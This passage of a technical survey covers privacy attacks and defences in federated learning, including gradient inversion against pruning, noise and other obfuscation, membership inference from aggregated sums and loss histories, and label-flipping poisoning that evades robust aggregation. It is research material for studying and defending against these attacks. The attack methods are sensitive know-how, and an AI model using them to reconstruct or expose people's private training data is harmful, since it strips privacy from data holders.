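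In a related defence, a trusted shuffler removes the parties' names and forwards their gradients in random order. In *Fingerprint Attack*, Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko (2023) worked out which of these anonymous gradients came from the same party, which is evidence that updates carry recognisable patterns. A linear layer's gradient depends on the layer's input, so a party whose text keeps to the same topic or style sends similar gradients from round to round. The attacker matches each gradient from one round with a different gradient from the next, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and repeats this to follow each party through training.

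They tested the attack on a small language model and measured purity, the share of gradients in a group that belong to the group's most common party.

- With 20 parties that each held newsgroup posts on one topic, purity was 1.00, a perfect result. Random grouping scored 0.21.
- With 70 parties that each held one speaker's side of many conversations, purity was 0.50, against 0.15 for random grouping.

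Raising the server's learning rate made the attack harder. On the newsgroup posts, a rate 100 times higher lowered purity to 0.53. Differential privacy with ε at about 2.2 lowered purity almost to the level of random grouping, but training then needed about three times as many rounds.

Xu and colleagues attacked complete, unmixed gradients, so their result does not apply directly to MixNN or FFL. It is more worrying for MixNN, which forwards layers intact, because the attack worked just as well with a single layer. A server might be able to track one party's first layer through training, and another of that party's layers separately. It would then have to match the two, perhaps by noticing that both appear in the same rounds. FFL scatters the parameters of every layer between two parties and normally changes the pairs each round, which should make each party harder to track.

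A test on another system also suggests that pieces of an update can be enough to identify its sender. *UnlinkableDFL* (Feng, Grübl and colleagues, 2026) describes a network without a central server, in which parties cut their models into fragments and send them to each other through a chain of relays that hides the sender. A curious recipient compared the fragments it had decrypted with a full update it had received from each sender in the first round. When the parties' data differed strongly and they sent all their fragments, the recipient identified the sender with an accuracy of 0.95 to 0.99. With nearly uniform data, accuracy was about 0.44. On the most uneven data, sending only a tenth of the fragments reduced accuracy from 0.97 to 0.52. Each fragment was an unbroken stretch of one party's parameters, so the fragments resemble MixNN's layers more than FFL's scattered swaps.

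### Inferring membership from the sum alone

Even perfect mixing leaves the server with the sum of the updates, which it needs to preserve accuracy. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) showed in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* that sums can be enough to identify which party holds a particular record.

The attack relies on different parties taking part in each round. Suppose each party always contributes the same number. If A and B add up to 5, B and C to 7, and A and C to 6, then A must be 2, B 3 and C 4. Real contributions change from round to round, so the server has to estimate them by regression, and doing this for every parameter would accumulate many small errors.

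The attack, PROLIN, estimates only one number per party. In each round, the server uses auxiliary data to train a detector that distinguishes updates computed with the target record from updates computed without it. The detector's score is a weighted sum of the parameters in an update, so the score of the combined update equals the total of the individual parties' scores. The server can split the totals from each round into a score for each party and work out which parties most likely hold the record.

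In the experiments, 10 of 50 parties took part in each of 300 rounds, and 5 of the 50 had the target record. Kerkouche and colleagues measured success by the F1 score, which equals 1 for a perfect result. The score peaked at 0.79 and 0.86 in two of the membership tests. The attack generally needed about 100 rounds to become reliable. It got weaker as the number of parties grew and when each party had more data, because a single record then changes the update less. Some parties in these tests had only 25 images.

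Kerkouche and colleagues tested PROLIN against secure aggregation, not mixing, but a server that receives mixed updates can add them up to get the same sums. PROLIN also requires knowing who took part in each round, which the FFL server knows because it selects the parties. Mixing the updates therefore doesn't guarantee that membership cannot be inferred. At best, mixing hides as much as secure aggregation, and it may hide less because the server also sees the individual pieces.

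### Colluding parties

In FFL, a single dishonest partner can undo the protection. Both partners know the mask. If B gives it to the server, the server can take A's remaining parameters from A's mixed update and the rest from B's, and recover A's complete update. Jebreel and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that attackers do not control the server. But a dishonest server could register parties of its own, and the reputation system would not catch them as long as they sent good updates. If a fifth of the parties worked for the server and partners were chosen at random, a party that took part in ten rounds would have an 89% chance of being paired with at least one of them.

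MixNN resists collusion better because the parties do not know how the proxy mixed the layers. But a server that controlled all the other parties in a round could recognise their layers and infer that the rest belonged to the victim. Secure aggregation also cannot protect a victim when the server controls every other party.

### Masks that hide the model from other parties

Sometimes the parties trust the server but not each other. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *An Accuracy-Lossless Perturbation Method for Defending Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, give the example of an insurance company whose competing subsidiaries train a model through headquarters. In their method, the server hides the shared model from the subsidiaries during training by disguising its parameters with secret random numbers before sending them out. It then removes the effect of these numbers from the gradients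 the subsidiaries return.

The method depends on a property of ReLU: multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Take a tiny network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output. The hidden weight is 3 and the output weight is 4, so an input of 2 gives a hidden value of 6 and a prediction of 24. The server masks the model in two steps:

1. It multiplies the hidden weight by a secret number, say 5, and divides the output weight by 5. The weights become 15 and 0.8, and the prediction is still 24.
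2. It adds a second secret, say 0.1, to the output weight, which becomes 0.9. The party now gets a hidden value of 30 and a prediction of 27.

If the correct answer is 20 and the loss is half the squared error, the party's gradient for the output weight is (27 − 20) · 30 = 210. The true gradient is (24 − 20) · 6 = 24. The party also sends a correction term, here 30 · 30 = 900, which it can calculate without knowing the secrets. The server then computes (210 − 0.1 · 900) / 5 = 24, which is exactly the true gradient. The real method does this for every layer and chooses new secrets in each round.

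Model accuracy was therefore the same as with ordinary training. Yang and colleagues report that membership inference by a curious party was right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing, compared with about 60% under three other defences. Reconstruction succeeded about 10% of the time on datasets with ten classes, also the same as guessing, compared with about 50% under the other defences.

They also prove that a party cannot work out the true prediction from the masked one, since infinitely many combinations of model and mask would fit. However, the proof covers only one prediction at a time, while the mask stays the same for every example in a round. A party has many labelled examples, and a well-trained model's predictions should be close to their labels. In the tiny network, a party that knew the answer should be about 24 could calculate (27 − 24) / 30 = 0.1 and remove the second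 mask. With many examples, it could probably estimate the mask quite well even when individual predictions are wrong.

The method does not protect anyone from the server, which can unmask each party's gradient. Yang and colleagues suggest adding encryption or secret sharing if the server might also try to infer private data. If the parties eventually receive the true model to use, they can attack it instead of the masked one.

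### Sharing a network that generates the parameters

HyperFL, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, keeps part of each party's model away from the server. *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extended version, HyperFL++. Each party's model has a feature extractor, which processes the input, and a classifier, which turns the features into a prediction. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the extractor's parameters from a short list of numbers, the embedding, so the party does not train the extractor directly.

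In each round, the party trains its classifier, then its hypernetwork and embedding. It sends only the hypernetwork to the server for averaging and keeps the classifier and embedding private. Earlier methods kept both the hypernetwork and the embeddings on the server, so the server could reconstruct every party's model. Guo and colleagues confirmed that gradient inversion works against these methods.

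A hypernetwork is usually much larger than the network it generates. HyperFL++ compresses it by replacing each long row of numbers with two short ones and multiplying every number in the first by every number in the second. Two rows of 100 numbers can replace a row of 10,000. For large pre-trained models, the hypernetwork generates only small added modules, called adapters, and the rest of the model stays fixed.

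Guo and colleagues report that HyperFL++ resists gradient inversion because it breaks the direct connection between the shared parameters and the private data. They also report that its accuracy and convergence speed are comparable to those of FedAvg.

A hypernetwork's gradients may still reveal enough about the extractor's gradient for an inversion attack. For example, a simple hypernetwork with an embedding of (0.5, 2) generates the extractor by adding 0.5 times one row of parameters to 2 times another. If the extractor's gradient is (4, −2, 6), the gradients for the two rows are (2, −1, 3) and (8, −4, 12). Both are multiples of the extractor's gradient, so the server learns its direction, and cosine-distance inversion compares only directions. The ratio between the two rows' gradients also reveals the embedding up to a single unknown factor.

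In HyperFL++, compression and several passes of local training would blur this pattern. The server also lacks the classifier, which it would normally need to calculate the gradient a guessed image would produce. Much of the protection may therefore come from keeping the classifier private, which a party could do without a hypernetwork.

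## Pruned, noisy and fake gradients

HyperFL keeps part of the model away from the server. A party can instead send an update for the whole model but distort its values. The distorted update must still contain enough information to train the model, and an attacker may be able to use that information too.

### Four ways to distort a gradient

Suppose a party's gradient is (10, −4, 2, 1), which has a length of 11 (the square root of 100 + 16 + 4 + 1). The party could distort it in four ways:

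- **Pruning** sets the smallest entries to zero. At a pruning rate of 50%, the party sends (10, −4, 0, 0).
- **Quantisation** rounds each entry to one of a few levels. With levels five apart, the party sends (10, −5, 0, 0). In the most extreme version it sends only the signs, (1, −1, 1, 1).
- **Clipping** shortens a gradient that is longer than a set limit. With a limit of 5.5, the party halves every entry and sends (5, −2, 1, 0.5).
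- **Added noise** changes every entry by a random amount. If the random numbers are −3, 1, 4 and −2, the party sends (7, −3, 6, −1).

Engineers developed pruning and quantisation to save bandwidth. Both usually reduce accuracy only slightly, which made them attractive as privacy defences. Clipping alone does little against cosine-distance inversion because it leaves the gradient's direction unchanged.

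Pruning, quantisation and clipping also do little to hide a label. If the score gradient is −0.8, 0.5, 0.3, the negative first value reveals the label, and it stays negative whether the party keeps only the entry with the largest magnitude, sends only the signs or halves every entry.

### Soteria

Sun and colleagues, who proposed Soteria in 2021, traced the leak to the representation, the list of numbers that enters a fully connected layer. That layer's weight gradient contains multiples of this list, so an attacker can search for an image that produces the same list. Before the party computes the gradient, Soteria zeroes the numbers whose removal will mislead the attacker most. It limits how many it changes so that the model can still learn.

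According to Li and colleagues, the party divides each number by its sensitivity to the input and sets the numbers with the highest results to zero. A number with low sensitivity changes much only if the image changes a lot, so an attacker who tries to match a false zero should end up with a very different image.

For example, suppose the input is a single pixel, the representation is (1, 2, 4), and the sensitivities are 0.5, 0.1 and 2. The results are 2, 20 and 2, so the party removes the second number. If the layer has two outputs with gradients of −0.5 and 0.5, its weight gradient changes from

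(−0.5, −1, −2), (0.5, 1, 2)

to

(−0.5, 0, −2), (0.5, 0, 2)

The zeros show the attacker which number is missing. Li and colleagues therefore treat Soteria as a mask on the gradient of one layer.

### Attacks that allow for the defence

Balunović and colleagues analysed gradient inversion in Bayesian terms. The attacker has a distorted gradient g′ and wants the most probable input x. By Bayes' rule,

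P(x | g′) ∝ P(g′ | x) · P(x)

P(x) is the image prior, and P(g′ | x) is the probability that the defence turns the gradient of x into g′. Taking logarithms gives a distance between gradients plus a penalty on unnatural images, as in the general inversion problem.

The right distance therefore depends on the defence. Squared distance suits Gaussian noise, but it doesn't suit a party that sends only the signs of its gradient. The gradients (10, −4, 2, 1) and (1, −9, 3, 5) would then look identical, because their signs match. An attack that uses the wrong distance can fail even when the distorted gradient still contains enough information to recover the image. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, also credit Balunović and colleagues with pointing out that Soteria disturbs only the defended layer, so an attacker can get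 around it.

Li and colleagues' generative attack applies a copy of the defence to each candidate's gradient before comparing it with the one the party sent. The attacker can estimate the defence's settings from the update. The length of each layer's gradient suggests the clipping limit, the share of zeros gives the pruning rate, and the zeros in the defended layer reveal Soteria's mask.

The tests ran the attack on gradients computed from single images with an untrained ResNet-18. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the clipping limit was 4, and the pruning rate was 90% for ordinary pruning and 80% for Soteria. For each defence, the table compares the generative attack with the best result from four older attacks. A higher PSNR or a lower LPIPS means a closer reconstruction.

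| Defence | CelebA faces, older attacks (PSNR) | CelebA faces, generative attack (PSNR) | ImageNet, older attacks (LPIPS) | ImageNet, generative attack (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3.1 | 11.1 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Clipping | 12.7 | 11.2 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Pruning | 5.3 | 11.1 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Soteria | 5.0 | 10.1 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

An image reconstructed at a PSNR of 11 does not closely resemble the original. The attack recovered hair, skin colour and head position, but not the exact face. It also recovered gender, but this was the training label, which the attacker had already read from the last layer.

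The ImageNet results may also depend heavily on the label. *CENSOR* tested the attack on six different photographs of birds, and the generator produced six similar birds that were typical of the correct class but did not look much like the originals.

### Learning to invert a distorted gradient

In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) train a network to recover images from their gradients, which avoids having to choose a distance between gradients. The attacker computes gradients for auxiliary images and applies the defence to them to produce the training data. To attack a different defence, the attacker only has to apply that defence to the training gradients instead.

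On CIFAR-10, the attacker had 50,000 auxiliary images, none of which the party had used. The table shows the average squared pixel error for single images on LeNet, so lower values mean worse privacy. The generative-prior attack comes from *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*.

| Defence | Cosine-distance inversion | Generative-prior attack | Learning to Invert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
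| Signs only | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.014 |
| 99% pruning | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.124 | 0.012 |

Without a defence, the learned attack did worse than the generative-prior attack, but it did better under all three defences. Pruning 99% of LeNet's gradient left about 150 of its 15,000 entries, which were still enough to reconstruct a rough picture.

The attacker did almost as well with 5,000 auxiliary images. If it had only images from other classes, it could add artificial ones with similar statistics. The error then rose to 0.036 for signs, 0.045 for pruning and 0.029 for noise. These errors were still well below those of the older attacks, except under pruning.

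The learned attack also worked on text. With 99% of the gradient pruned for BERT, a language model, it put 58.9% of words or word fragments in the right place, compared with 5.7% for an older attack, TAG. On another text dataset, TAG was right 74% of the time without a defence and 100% of the time when the party sent only the signs of its gradient values. Wu and colleagues attribute this to TAG's distance measure, which suited signs better than full gradients.

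The researchers tested batches of no more than four images or one piece of text, and expect larger batches to make the attacker's network harder to train. The attacker trains this network on gradients from one version of the shared model, so it would probably need to retrain the network as that model changes. Training took about an hour and a half for images.

### Larger photographs and several passes of training

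Yue and colleagues tested their attack on batches of 16 ImageNet photographs, with five passes of local training before each update. Each photograph had 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 values. The attack searches for a smaller version of each photograph with 3,072 values, then uses a network trained on public photographs to restore the detail.

Cosine-distance inversion failed in this setting even without a defence, so any defence tested against it would have seemed to work. The new attack improved LPIPS from about 0.7 to 0.2 on undefended updates. It also recovered recognisable photographs after 3-bit quantisation and after 95% pruning. When the party sent only signs, the attacker could still make out the main objects by comparing the signs with a smooth approximation of the sign function.

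A rough count suggests that so much survives because the remaining gradient values still far outnumber the unknowns. ResNet-18, one of the networks they used, has about 11 million parameters, so 95% pruning leaves about 550,000 gradient values, while reconstructing 16 reduced photographs involves only 49,152 unknowns. Huang, Gupta and colleagues had likewise found images recognisable after 90% pruning.

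Neither Soteria nor PRECODE, which adds a randomised block to the network, stopped the attack. Yue and colleagues also tested FedCDP, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. When the noise was as strong as the gradient, most of the photographs' structure was still visible. With noise of 100 times the gradient's power, some structure remained, but model accuracy dropped severely.

No defence gave both high accuracy and strong privacy. However, Yue and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 and privacy on ImageNet, because they had already used ImageNet to train the attacker's network. Their comparison therefore does not show the exact trade-off for either dataset.

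### CAFE's fake gradients

*CAFE* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed replacing the gradient's values with random ones. It first developed an attack on vertical federated learning, where the server knows which customers are in each batch. By comparing overlapping batches, the server can separate the customers' contributions, much as PROLIN separates those of different parties. The attack recovered 800 images from batches of up to 100, so large batches gave no protection.

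The defence is meant to keep the order of the gradient's entries but not their values. The party does the following:

1. It draws 1,000 random vectors and sorts each from highest to lowest.
2. It sorts the real gradient and picks the closest random vector. If none is close enough, it draws new ones.
3. It puts the highest random value where the highest real entry was, and so on down the list.

With the gradient (10, −4, 2, 1) and the random values 8, 3, −1 and −5, the party sends (8, −5, 3, −1).

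On CIFAR-10, this lowered the PSNR of the reconstructions from 28.7 to 7.7. After 8,000 steps, the training loss was 1.15 with fake gradients and 0.46 with real ones, although Jin and colleagues say that training remains effective. They compared loss rather than accuracy. They also argue that training still converges if the fake gradient stays close enough to the real one, but a closer match is likely to leak more, as it did in FedDef.

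Jin and colleagues tested the defence only against their original attack. An attacker who knew about the defence could compare the order of the entries instead of their values. Choosing among 1,000 vectors adds little uncertainty, because long lists of random numbers are almost the same once sorted. With the variance they used, about half the values in every list are below 0 and a quarter are above 0.7.

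The published pseudocode also differs from the description. It limits each real entry to a range set by the matching random value. When that value is positive, a real entry already within the range is sent unchanged.

### Updates at right angles to the gradient

*CENSOR* describes a defence in which a party sends an update perpendicular to its real gradient. For each layer, the party draws a random vector, subtracts the part along the real gradient, and scales the rest to the real gradient's length. If the real gradient is (3, 4) and the random vector is (5, 0), the part along the gradient is (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it leaves (3.2, −2.4), which the party scales up to (4, −3). The party makes 20 such updates and sends the one that reduces its loss most.

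The designers compared defences on an untrained ResNet-18 and averaged the results over ten single images from each dataset. The table shows PSNR on ImageNet. The GIFD attack searches a generator's inner layers as well as its latent vectors.

| Defence | Cosine-distance inversion | GIFD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Noise | 16.3 | 18.2 |
| Clipping | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Pruning | 19.4 | 19.5 |
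| Soteria | 12.2 | 20.6 |
| CENSOR | 12.5 | 13.3 |

Soteria worked well against cosine-distance inversion but hardly at all against GIFD, while CENSOR was effective against both. The party can also build its random vectors from the gradients of other photographs. When those photographs showed black grouse, Li and colleagues' generative attack produced images of grouse.

In a separate test with 100 parties and uneven data, a model trained on CIFAR-10 reached about 86% accuracy with or without CENSOR. This is surprising because a small step perpendicular to the gradient barely changes the loss. CENSOR's designers intend it for the first few rounds, when inversion works best, so most of the training may have used ordinary updates.

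Another possible reason is a serious weakness in the published algorithm. It starts with the real gradient as the best option and replaces it only if a perpendicular update lowers the loss. If none of the 20 perpendicular updates does, the party sends its real gradient. This could also explain why an attacker recovered some meaningful images when the party tried one or five updates, but none when it tried ten or 20.

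The designers also tested an adaptive attacker that generated its own perpendicular gradients and averaged them. The PSNR barely changed, from 13.3 to 13.4 on ImageNet. But this attacker didn't use the fact that the update has the same length as the real gradient in every layer. In the example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have a length of 5. An attacker with a list of candidate images could compute each one's gradient and compare the lengths. Comparing them across many layers could identify a single image, though averaging over a batch would make this much harder.

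### A server that changes the weights

In *ARES*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) considered a malicious server that alters the model's weights but not its architecture. The server applies the method from *Robbing the Fed* to a fully connected layer already in the model, which recovers the layer's inputs rather than the images themselves. It then looks for the simplest image that would produce those inputs, relying on the fact that natural images can be compressed.

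On batches of 32 ImageNet photographs, ARES reached an average PSNR of 104.9 without a defence, while Robbing the Fed reached 16.6 on the same convolutional network. Under quantisation, pruning and noise, ARES's PSNR was about 5, 3 and 2.5 times that of Robbing the Fed. Stronger distortion reduced image quality, but with noise at ε = 10 the PSNR was still about 20, above the limit of 15 that Fan and colleagues use for a private image. Gong and colleagues report that lowering ε further caused a significant drop in training accuracy.

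Both networks in these tests had only four layers. The attack also requires one layer to have identical weights for every neuron, which a party could notice by inspecting the model.

### Noise with and without a guarantee

Adding noise provides differential privacy only if the party first limits how much one record can change the update, usually by clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length C. Without this limit, an unusual record could change the gradient by any amount, so no fixed level of noise would be enough to hide it. After clipping, the party adds noise with a standard deviation of σC and calculates ε from σ and the number of updates it will send.

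Li and colleagues' noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and no clipping, therefore has no such guarantee. They also combined it with clipping at 4 and described the result as the defence used in local differential privacy, in which each party protects its own update. But swapping one image for another could still change the gradient by up to 8, or 80 times the standard deviation of the noise, so any guarantee at that setting would be almost meaningless. Noise without a guarantee can still reduce accuracy, as it did by ten percentage points in the SpooFL tests on CIFAR-10.

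FedCDP does calibrate its noise. Yue and colleagues used settings from ε = 1.0 to ε = 108, and concluded from their reconstructions that differential privacy may not protect details such as an image's pixels. The weaker settings are poor evidence for this because they guarantee so little. At ε = 15.2, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about four million, so a successful reconstruction doesn't contradict the guarantee. The paper also lists ε = 108 beside the strongest noise. More noise should give a lower ε, so the list looks reversed.

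If the strongest noise does correspond to ε = 1, it is more surprising that some structure was still visible. One possible explanation is that calculations of ε often rely on the random selection of parties and examples to hide who contributed. That selection hides less from a server that knows which party sent an update, so the guarantee against such a server would be weaker.

How much accuracy a party gives up for a real privacy guarantee also depends on how well it tunes the training. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, the loss under differential privacy stayed near its starting value of about 2.8 and was practically identical at ε = 0.1 and ε = 10. This shows that training failed at those settings, but not how much accuracy a well-tuned version would lose.

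## Obfuscation against membership inference

A party can distort its gradient enough that nobody could recover a training photograph from it, but an attacker may still be able to tell that the party trained on that photograph. Hiding a record's contents does not prevent membership inference, because the attacker already has the record and only checks how well the model fits it.

### Following one record through training

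Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, describe a simple attack that uses the model from every round. The attacker computes each model's loss on a given record and counts the rounds in which the loss fell. If the count is above a threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the loss on one patient's record goes 2.0, 1.6, 1.7, 1.1, 0.8, 0.5, and the loss on another's goes 2.0, 1.7, 1.8, 1.5, 1.6, 1.6. The first falls in four of five rounds and the second in two. With a threshold of three falls, the attacker infers that only the first patient's record was in the training data.

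*FedMIA* (2025) adds a comparison with the other parties. Most of them have never trained on the record, so their models show what loss to expect without it. If nine parties' models have losses between 1.2 and 1.6 on the record and the tenth party's model has a loss of 0.4, the tenth party probably trained on it. The attack combines this evidence over many rounds.

An attacker can also look for the record's gradient g inside a party's update u. Bai and colleagues describe a test that, in simplified form, counts the record as a member if

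‖u‖² − ‖u − g‖² > 0

The test relies on the gradients of different records being almost perpendicular in a large model. Suppose a party trains on two records with gradients (2, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), so its update is (2, 3, 0), with a squared length of 13. Subtracting the first record's gradient reduces the squared length to 9, a difference of 4. Subtracting the gradient of an outside record, (0, 0, 2), increases it to 17, a difference of −4.

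This test could be a problem for FedDef and Refiner, which both keep the update close to the real gradient. An attacker might reconstruct only noise from such an update and still detect the record in it.

### Membership attacks on reconstruction defences

*PPIDSG* (Ma, Yao and Xu, 2024) tested label and membership attacks against five defences that mainly aim to prevent image reconstruction. The defences were ATS, which transforms the images before training; EtC, which scrambles blocks of pixels; FedCG, which uses a generative network; gradient pruning; and noise with clipping.

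The label attack estimated how many images in a batch of 64 belonged to each class. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with LeNet and the ReLU activation function.

| Defence | Labels recovered |
|---|---|
| ATS | 92.2% |
| EtC | 96.9% |
| Noise with clipping | 90.6–92.2% |
| Pruning | 89.1–90.6% |
| FedCG | 82.8% |

With the sigmoid activation function, the attack recovered 100% of the labels under all five defences. Transforming or scrambling an image leaves its label unchanged, so neither method hides it.

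In the membership attack, the server averaged the models of all parties except the victim. It ran half of its auxiliary images through the victim's model and half through the averaged model, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets of predictions. Against ATS on CIFAR-10, this attack was right 84.3% of the time. An older attack that used only one model was right 51.9% of the time, so testing with it alone would have made ATS look safe.

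However, the 84.3% may overstate the leak. None of the auxiliary images came from the training data, so the classifier learned to tell two models apart rather than training images from new ones. The paper also does not specify which model produced the predictions in the final test. If each image went through its owner's model, the attack could have succeeded by recognising the model alone.

Of the defences Ma and colleagues tested, only EtC and their own method clearly weakened the membership attack. Their method keeps the classifier private and shares an image generator instead. They conclude that sharing a trained classifier is the main source of leakage.

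### Why defending alone falls short

Many defences against membership inference are designed to stop the finished model from overfitting. *United We Defend* points out that this leaves the models from earlier rounds unprotected. Adding noise in every round protects them all, but makes it hard to keep the model accurate.

A defence can also make a party's records stand out if the other parties do not use it. Without a defence, records from different parties have similar loss curves, especially if the parties hold similar data. If one party limits how closely its model fits its records, the loss on those records stays higher, as it does for records nobody trained on. The attacker can then use the higher loss to distinguish that party's records from those of undefended parties.

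The paper tested existing defences on CIFAR-100 with two of ten parties defending themselves. It measured attack success by AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and by the share of members an attacker could identify while misclassifying only 0.1% of non-members as members. Against FedMIA-II, a version of the FedMIA attack, pruning raised the AUC from 0.82 to 0.86. MixUp lowered it to 0.65 but raised the share of members identified from 12.4% to 16.7%. MixUp therefore protected records on average but left more of them open to confident identification.

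### A coalition of defenders

*United We Defend* proposes CoFedMID, in which several parties coordinate their defence. They might be one person's devices or hospitals under the same administration. A randomly chosen member acts as coordinator, without seeing the others' data or models. The defence has three parts:

1. In each round, the coordinator assigns every member a set of classes, and the member trains only on images from those classes. The sets overlap as little as possible and shrink over time, from 50 classes to 20 on CIFAR-100.
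2. From round 10, members reuse some of the images they left out, choosing groups that have improved the model most. They add a soft label to discourage overconfidence. If the model gives a dog photograph a 0.64 probability of being a dog, the soft label keeps that 0.64 and spreads the remaining 0.36 evenly over the other classes.
3. Members add noise to the last part of their models, chosen so that it cancels out in the server's average. If two members with equal amounts of data draw 0.3 and 0.1, they subtract the average and use 0.1 and −0.1.

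With 20 classes each, five members can cover all 100 classes without overlap, but two can cover only 40, so they depend on the undefended parties for the rest.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 for 100 rounds with ten parties and ran seven attacks that follow the model over time. Each cell shows the AUC, followed by the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack on CIFAR-100 | No defence | Two defenders | Five defenders |
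|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-Series | 0.65, 10.5% | 0.54, 2.3% | 0.50, 3.3% |
| Avg-Cosine | 0.78, 6.4% | 0.50, 2.1% | 0.50, 2.5% |
| FedMIA-I | 0.72, 4.9% | 0.52, 1.0% | 0.54, 0.2% |
| FedMIA-II | 0.82, 12.4% | 0.57, 3.1% | 0.51, 0.5% |
| FTA-C | 0.71, 2.2% | 0.51, 2.2% | 0.52, 4.2% |
| FTA-L | 0.80, 2.2% | 0.58, 0.3% | 0.56, 0.1% |
| SeqMIA | 0.89, 10.6% | 0.54, 0.1% | 0.59, 0.7% |

CoFedMID brought most AUC values close to the level of random guessing. The FTA-C attack was the exception to the general improvement, as it found nearly twice as many members at the strict threshold when five parties used the defence.

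Model accuracy fell from 46% to 45% with two defenders and 43% with five. With all ten parties defending, it fell by four percentage points, compared with 16 for differentially private training and 21 for MixUp. Yet SeqMIA still found 46.8% of members under differentially private training. Under a guarantee of ε, an attacker can find members at no more than about e^ε times the false-positive rate, so this result implies an ε of at least 6. The noise was therefore too weak for a strong guarantee, even though it greatly reduced accuracy.

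Uneven data made the undefended parties much more vulnerable. Without a defence, FedMIA-II found 76.0% of members in the most uneven setting. When two parties used CoFedMID, it found 0.2%, although the AUC was still 0.66.

Most of CoFedMID's protection comes from using each image about half as often as in ordinary training. With five defenders, restricting the classes alone lowered the AUC of FedMIA-II to 0.51 and of SeqMIA to 0.59, the same as with all three parts. Reusing images mainly recovered accuracy, but it was risky without the measures against overconfidence, which lowered SeqMIA's AUC from 0.80 to 0.59.

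### Attacking the coalition

The designers also tested an attacker who knows which parties belong to the coalition and averages their models, which cancels the noise. They conclude that CoFedMID is robust to this attack. With five defenders, FedMIA-II had an AUC of only 0.55 but found 5.4% of members, compared with 0.5% when it attacked individual models. Without any defence, the averaging attack found only 1.5%. So the attacker could find the coalition's most exposed records more easily than one would expect from the AUC.

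A server might be able to remove the noise without identifying the coalition. As published, the method adds the same random number to every parameter in the protected part of a member's model. The server could probably estimate that number from the average change across those parameters and subtract it.

The server could also use the changing class assignments as a clue to membership. Chen and Vikalo showed that an update reveals roughly how many examples of each class a party used. The server could therefore compare a record's loss in rounds that used its class with its loss in rounds that did not. The adaptive test did not include this attack.

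CoFedMID adds only about 20 KB of communication per member over the whole of training, but local training took about 1.4 times as long on average. It assumes that the coordinator and all members are honest, and its designers leave poisoning attacks for future work.

### Using false labels to expose members

Attackers can use false labels to make a record's membership easier to detect. *Truth Serum* (2022) showed this for ordinary training on pooled data. The attacker adds copies of the target record with a wrong label, then checks the trained model's loss on the record with its correct label.

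An attacker can widen the gap in loss between members and non-members by adding mislabelled copies of an example. Suppose the attacker adds eight copies of a dog photograph labelled "cat". If the victim's data include the same photograph labelled "dog", one label in nine is correct, and a model that fits these labels exactly gives "dog" a probability of 1/9, for a loss of 2.2. If the victim does not have the photograph, all the labels are "cat", so the probability of "dog" can fall much further. At a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9.

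On CIFAR-100, an attacker seeking to identify half of the targeted members misclassified 2.5% of non-members as members without poisoning and 0.025% with it. Poisoning also made previously safe records vulnerable.

*Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to federated learning. Malicious participants train on the target records with wrong labels, which pushes the shared model towards misclassifying them. If an honest party has one of these records with its correct label, that party's training pushes the model back towards the correct label. The attacker therefore treats a record as a member if the model still classifies it correctly.

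A server that uses robust aggregation might reject such an update, so the attacker mixes in gradients from correctly labelled examples. It adjusts the mixture so that the angle between its update and any honest one is no larger than the widest angle between two honest updates. The server may then discard an honest party's update instead, which is the scapegoat in the title.

The table shows attack accuracy when the parties held similar data. In the passive attack, the attacker only observes training. With the angle filter, the researchers' own defence, the server discards the updates with the largest average angle to the others.

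| Dataset | Passive attack, plain averaging | Poisoning, plain averaging | Poisoning, pruning | Poisoning, noise | Poisoning, angle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas100 (hospital records) | 64.3% | 89.7% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 91.3% | 71.3% |
| STL-10 | 61.7% | 90.0% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 82.7% |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 63.0% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 92.0% | 78.6% |

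Pruning and noise barely affected the attack. The angle filter helped more, but the attacker was still right at least 71% of the time.

These figures come from the attack's best round, which a real attacker might not be able to identify. The main test also let the attacker see every honest party's gradient. When the attacker saw only the malicious participants' gradients, its accuracy on the hospital records fell from 89.7% to 84.3% under plain averaging. The attack also weakened as more honest parties joined.

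*Enhance membership inference attacks in federated learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines flipped labels with the history of the model's confidence on a record. According to *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), the attacker first flips labels, such as 1 to 7, to shift the boundary between the classes. The attacker then measures the model's confidence after each pass through the data and gives the sequence to AdaBoost, a classifier that combines many simple rules. The sequence shows how the model responds to the false labels over time, which a single measurement would miss.

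### When an honest party flips its own labels

An honest party that flips labels might confuse some of these attacks. Suppose a hospital changes a scan's label from "healthy" to "tumour" before training. An attacker who tracks the scan's loss under the label "healthy" may see it rise and conclude that the hospital does not have the scan. The attack by Mo and colleagues could make the same mistake, because it relies on an honest party pushing the model back towards the correct label.

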